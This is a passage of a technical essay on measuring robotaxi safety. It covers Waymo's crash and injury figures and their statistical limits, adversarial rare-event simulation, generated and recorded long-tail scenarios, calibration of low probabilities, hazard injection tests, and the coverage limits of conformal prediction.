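With no fatal crashes, Waymo would have almost exactly reached the national rate, but there has been at least one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot. The impact threw the motorcyclist into the path of another car, and the motorcyclist died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after the period in the table, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died.

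These descriptions do not suggest that Waymo's software caused either death. A fair comparison still has to include both deaths, because the figures for human drivers also include crashes regardless of fault.

The national rate is only a rough benchmark. It counts deaths on all roads, including motorways and rural roads, whereas the table counts crashes involving a Waymo car. A collision between two human-driven cars that kills one person adds one death to the national total but involves two vehicles. The human rate is also changing: NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle* (2026) gives 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026. To match that, a fleet would have to drive about 303 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatalities.

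The table also treats Waymo's software as unchanged over time. Understanding AI estimates that the fleet drove almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025. If a new version drove 15 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound for that version alone would be 20 per 100 million miles, about 18 times the national death rate. Mileage from older versions is still relevant if the new version behaves similarly, but that similarity has to be shown.

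### What the injury figures show

Injuries are common enough to support much firmer conclusions. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways.

| Crashes on surface streets | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 |
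| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, even with only three serious crashes. If the human figure is correct, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 percent. The pedestrian figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars handle ordinary pedestrian hazards better than the average human driver, but they do not show how the cars handle a particular rare situation, such as a child running out from a queue outside a school.

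The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found a smaller but still large difference using another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas. The reports included no fatal crashes, but the cars had driven only about 50 million miles, so the upper bound on their fatal crash rate was 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national death rate.

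Both comparisons have limits. Human drivers include people who are drunk or distracted, so a lower crash rate does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage figures by speed limit, although nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people who could be injured. The cities where Waymo operates get little snow, and Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for the time of day.

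### Harms that crash rates leave out

Crash statistics can also miss the harm from too much caution. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and an injury or airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of Waymo's apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long, and a couple may have been phantom braking.

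In one case, a routing error sent a car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV driving around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out such a crash because it covers only surface streets and counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo.

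The same review describes a car that ran over a teenager's foot after he got out while it was moving, then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes. Staying put would have been right in the Cruise collision, but here it prolonged the harm. A test of behaviour after a collision therefore needs to include both cases where moving is dangerous and cases where staying put is dangerous.

Fleet data can also miss a hazard that has not yet led to a crash. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing over cars that passed stopped school buses reported no collisions, so a crash rate would have shown no problem. To find such failures, an evaluator has to count violations and near misses and divide them by the number of encounters instead of miles. If a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses and passes none illegally, the upper bound on its violation rate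 is about 1 in 670 encounters, regardless of how many miles the cars drove elsewhere.

### Making dangerous events more common in simulation

Simulation can supply more encounters, but ordinary random simulation is as slow at finding rare failures as a planner's random sampling. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that estimating a failure probability of one in a billion to within 10 percent takes 100 billion runs. At one second each, those runs would take more than 3,000 years on a single computer.

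Accelerated testing instead makes dangerous behaviour more frequent and then reweights the results, as importance sampling does in a planner. Corso and colleagues train an adversary, a program that controls the uncertain parts of the simulation and tries to make the system fail. In an earlier driving study that they describe, these were a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. Their training method works as follows:

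1. Specify how often each movement or sensor error would occur in normal conditions.
2. Run a batch of simulations with the adversary's current behaviour.
3. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure. If few runs failed, temporarily count the most dangerous share as failures.
4. Change the adversary so that it produces those runs more often, giving more weight to the ones that are likelier in normal conditions.
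5. Repeat with a stricter definition of failure until it matches the real one.
6. Estimate the failure rate from the reweighted failures.

A single adversary may keep producing the same kind of failure, so Corso and colleagues train several and combine their samples. Including normal behaviour in the mixture limits how inaccurate the estimate can become. Their experiments used a controller that balances a pendulum, a much simpler problem than traffic.

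Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure, which helps engineers find a fault but does not give them a failure rate. Suppose a car can hit a pedestrian in one way that has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or in any of 1,000 slightly different ways that each have a probability of 1 in 10 million. The search would report the first, although the others are ten times as likely in total. Fixing only that failure would leave most of the risk in place.

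Adversaries are also hard to train, because most driving data are uneventful and contain nothing to learn from. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng and colleagues introduced dense reinforcement learning, which removes moments irrelevant to safety from the training data and joins up the rest. They tested a real automated car on test tracks with simulated traffic, and reported that the adversaries sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. A factor of 1,000 would reduce 275 million miles to 275,000.

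Henry Liu and Shuo Feng called the wider problem the "curse of rarity" in 2024. As safety-critical events become rarer, each batch of data contains less information about them and estimates become noisier, which makes a system harder to improve and test as it becomes safer.

As in planning, reweighting cannot correct a traffic model that underestimates how often dangerous behaviour happens. A useful check is to run the simulator without an adversary and compare how often common events happen there and in real logs. If hard stops for pedestrians happen four times as often in the logs, the simulator's crash estimate is not believable either.

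An adversary can also cause a collision by behaving in a physically impossible way, or by stepping out so late that no reasonable speed would have prevented it. The evaluator should remove the impossible cases and count the unavoidable ones separately. Removing the unavoidable cases would hide real harm, and training on them could teach the car to drive very slowly everywhere.

### Generated scenarios and recorded long-tail sets

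Generative models can create situations that no one has written into a simulator. In February 2026, Waymo described a world model based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive scenes. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar data, and engineers can change a scene with a text description, a new layout or a different path for the car. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road.

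Such scenes are useful for finding failures, and a failure such as driving into the elephant is informative even if elephants are rare. A pass is harder to interpret because the generated lidar returns from an elephant may be much clearer than real ones, and the model may make other road users behave too safely, as Vista and GEM did in the accident scenes. Before relying on a pass, an evaluator could use the model to recreate some real encounters and check whether the detector's confidence scores match those from the original recordings.

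A generator also has no natural way to show how often a scene occurs. A developer can produce 10,000 tornadoes in an afternoon, so the share of generated scenes that a car passes is not a measure of road safety. Engineers need the frequency from another source, such as weather records or fleet logs:

failure rate = Σ frequency of situation × failure probability in that situation.

WOD-E2E, a dataset Waymo's researchers published in 2025, contains 4,021 recorded segments of real driving, about 12 hours in total, showing situations that occur less than 0.03 percent of the time. Human raters grade alternative paths from 0 to 10, and a model's score depends on how close its path is to the ones they graded. This is better than treating the driver's recorded path as the only correct answer, because an unusual situation may have several good responses.

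The recordings are clearly realistic, although the other road users can't react to a path that the model proposes. The frequency of the recorded situations is also roughly known, so a result on the dataset can be related to ordinary driving. If a model made no serious mistake in 4,021 independent segments, the upper bound on its failure rate in such situations would be about 1 in 1,340. Multiplying this by the situations' frequency of 0.03 percent gives an upper bound of one such failure in about 4.5 million segments of ordinary driving. This bound is far stronger than 4,021 random segments would give, but it covers only the kinds of situation in the dataset, which are still unlikely to include a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles.

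### Checking low probabilities

Tests of the whole car do not show why it succeeded. In Tempe, the car slowed slightly for a planned right turn but did not respond to the pedestrian, and the slowing might have counted as caution in a simple test. Engineers therefore also need to test the components.

A predictor is calibrated if events to which it assigns a probability of 1 percent happen about 1 percent of the time. Common events dominate standard summaries of calibration. Suppose a predictor gives a step-out a probability of 1 in 10,000 on each of 100,000 passes, and 100 people step out instead of the expected 10. The average error is only 0.09 percentage points, which would look excellent in a summary. But the predicted probability is below the 1-in-4,750 break-even point and the true one is above it, so the car will keep its speed when it should slow down.

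Evaluators should therefore group low predicted probabilities by order of magnitude and compare the number of events in each group with the number predicted. About 20 occurrences are enough to detect a twofold error. Observing that many step-outs takes around 20,000 passes, which is practical for a large fleet. This isn't practical for an event that happens once in 10 million passes, so evaluators have to rely on simulation or cautious bounds instead. They should also investigate any event whose predicted probability was zero, regardless of the averages.

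### Whether an error would have changed the plan

Many errors in perception and prediction have no effect on driving. Planner-aware evaluation measures the ones that do. The evaluator runs the planner once with the system's own belief and once with a corrected belief, then compares the costs of the two plans under the corrected one. For the parked van, where the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the results are:

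| Probability the system uses | Planner's choice | Extra cost per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Keep speed | 7.5 |
| 1 in 100 | Slow down | 0 |
| 15 in 100 | Crawl | 57.5 |

The last row shows that the method also detects excessive caution.

Jonah Philion and colleagues proposed a related score for perception in 2020. It compares a learned planner's predictions of where the vehicle will drive given the detected objects with its predictions given the true objects. Missing a pedestrian in the road therefore affects the score much more than missing one far away on the pavement.

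The result of this kind of test depends on the planner. If the planner ignores pedestrians behind vans, deleting them from its input changes nothing, and perception will look fine from the score. The evaluator should first check that the planner responds when its input marks someone as certain to be about to step out. It also helps to repeat the comparison with a second planner known to account for the hazard.

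### Following an injected hazard

An injection test adds a known hazard and records how each stage processes it. For example, engineers can insert a half-hidden pedestrian into recorded camera and lidar data, then look for that person in the detections, tracks, predictions and the futures that the planner evaluates. If the hazard disappears at one stage, they can insert it again just after that stage to check whether the later stages handle it, because fixing the first fault may only expose another one.

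Each test needs a matching run without the pedestrian. Otherwise, a car that brakes for every van would get a perfect result.

End-to-end networks may have no list of objects to inspect, but engineers can change only the pedestrian in the input and measure how the planned speed changes. They can also train a small additional network to predict the positions of road users from the main network's internal values. If it locates the pedestrian, those values contained the information, but the planner may not have used it.

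A planner may also exclude a hazard by design. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) describes a planner that saves computing time by using an accurate, slow predictor for dangerous obstacles and a simple, fast one for less dangerous obstacles. It leaves obstacles with negligible estimated collision risk out of its safety constraints altogether. An injection test would show whether the planner leaves out a person who is about to step out.

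### What conformal prediction guarantees

Yang and colleagues put safety margins around the remaining obstacles with conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a margin with a guaranteed coverage rate. It works with any predictor and does not assume that errors follow a bell curve:

1. Set aside recordings that the predictor has not been trained on.
2. Measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions in each one.
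3. Sort these *N* errors from smallest to largest.
4. To allow a failure probability of δ, use the error at position (*N* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the radius of the margin.

With 1,000 recordings and 95 percent coverage, the radius is the 951st smallest error. A new obstacle then has at least a 95 percent chance of being inside the margin. To cover 20 future moments together, Yang and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability by 20, which raises the radius to the 999th smallest error. Wider margins make the freezing robot problem more likely.

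The guarantee holds only if the new situation comes from the same distribution as the recordings. Yang and colleagues also assume that obstacles do not react to the robot. Pedestrians do react, and they may behave differently around a robotaxi than around the cars in the recordings.

Even if these assumptions hold, the coverage is an average over all encounters. Suppose a car meets 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 980 walk normally and 20 suddenly step into the road. If the margins contain 950 of the 980 and none of the 20, coverage is 95 percent, but the method has failed in every dangerous case. If only 1 pedestrian in 1,000 steps out, even 99.9 percent coverage can miss all of them.

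Engineers can calibrate the margin separately for dangerous encounters, but they need enough recordings of them. Coverage of 95 percent requires at least 19 recordings, and with only 19 the margin equals the largest error among them. A failure probability of 1 in 4,750 requires at least 4,749. Engineers also need a way to recognise a dangerous encounter before the person steps out, so that the car uses the right margin.

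Another difficulty is that Yang and colleagues calculate collision probabilities by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the conformal radius. If the 95 percent radius is 1 metre, the probability of an error of more than 2 metres under this distribution is 1 in 160,000. If people step that far from their predicted path once in 1,000 encounters, the estimate is 160 times too low. The planner might then drop the obstacle as negligible, and the coverage guarantee would not apply to it.

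### Tracing one hazard through a system

The following procedure uses the example of the person behind the parked van. An evaluator should fix or bypass each failure before testing the next stage, because a hazard that one stage has dropped cannot be used to test the stages after it.

| Step | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the target | Estimate from logs how often people step out, and calculate the break-even probability for slowing | No credible range for the rate, or no figure for the cost of slowing |
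| 2. Check the hidden area | Before anyone is visible, inspect what the system believes about the space behind the van | The system treats unseen space as empty |
| 3. Check detection | Insert a person at several levels of visibility and record even the low scores | Weak detections appear in frame after frame, but the threshold deletes them all |
| 4. Check tracking and labels | Hide the person briefly and make the label uncertain | The person's history restarts, or "pedestrian" drops to zero |
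| 5. Check prediction | List every predicted path and its probability after any cut-off | No path enters the lane, or its probability is on the wrong side of the break-even point |
| 6. Check sampling | Count how many planning cycles include a step-out within the normal time limit | Most cycles include none, or the chosen speed jumps from one cycle to the next |
| 7. Check the decision | Raise the step-out probability gradually from 0 to 1 and record the planner's choice | The choice never changes, or changes far from the break-even point |
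| 8. Drive the whole system | Repeat the pass with and without a person, at realistic speeds | The car slows only when it is too late to stop, or crawls past empty vans |
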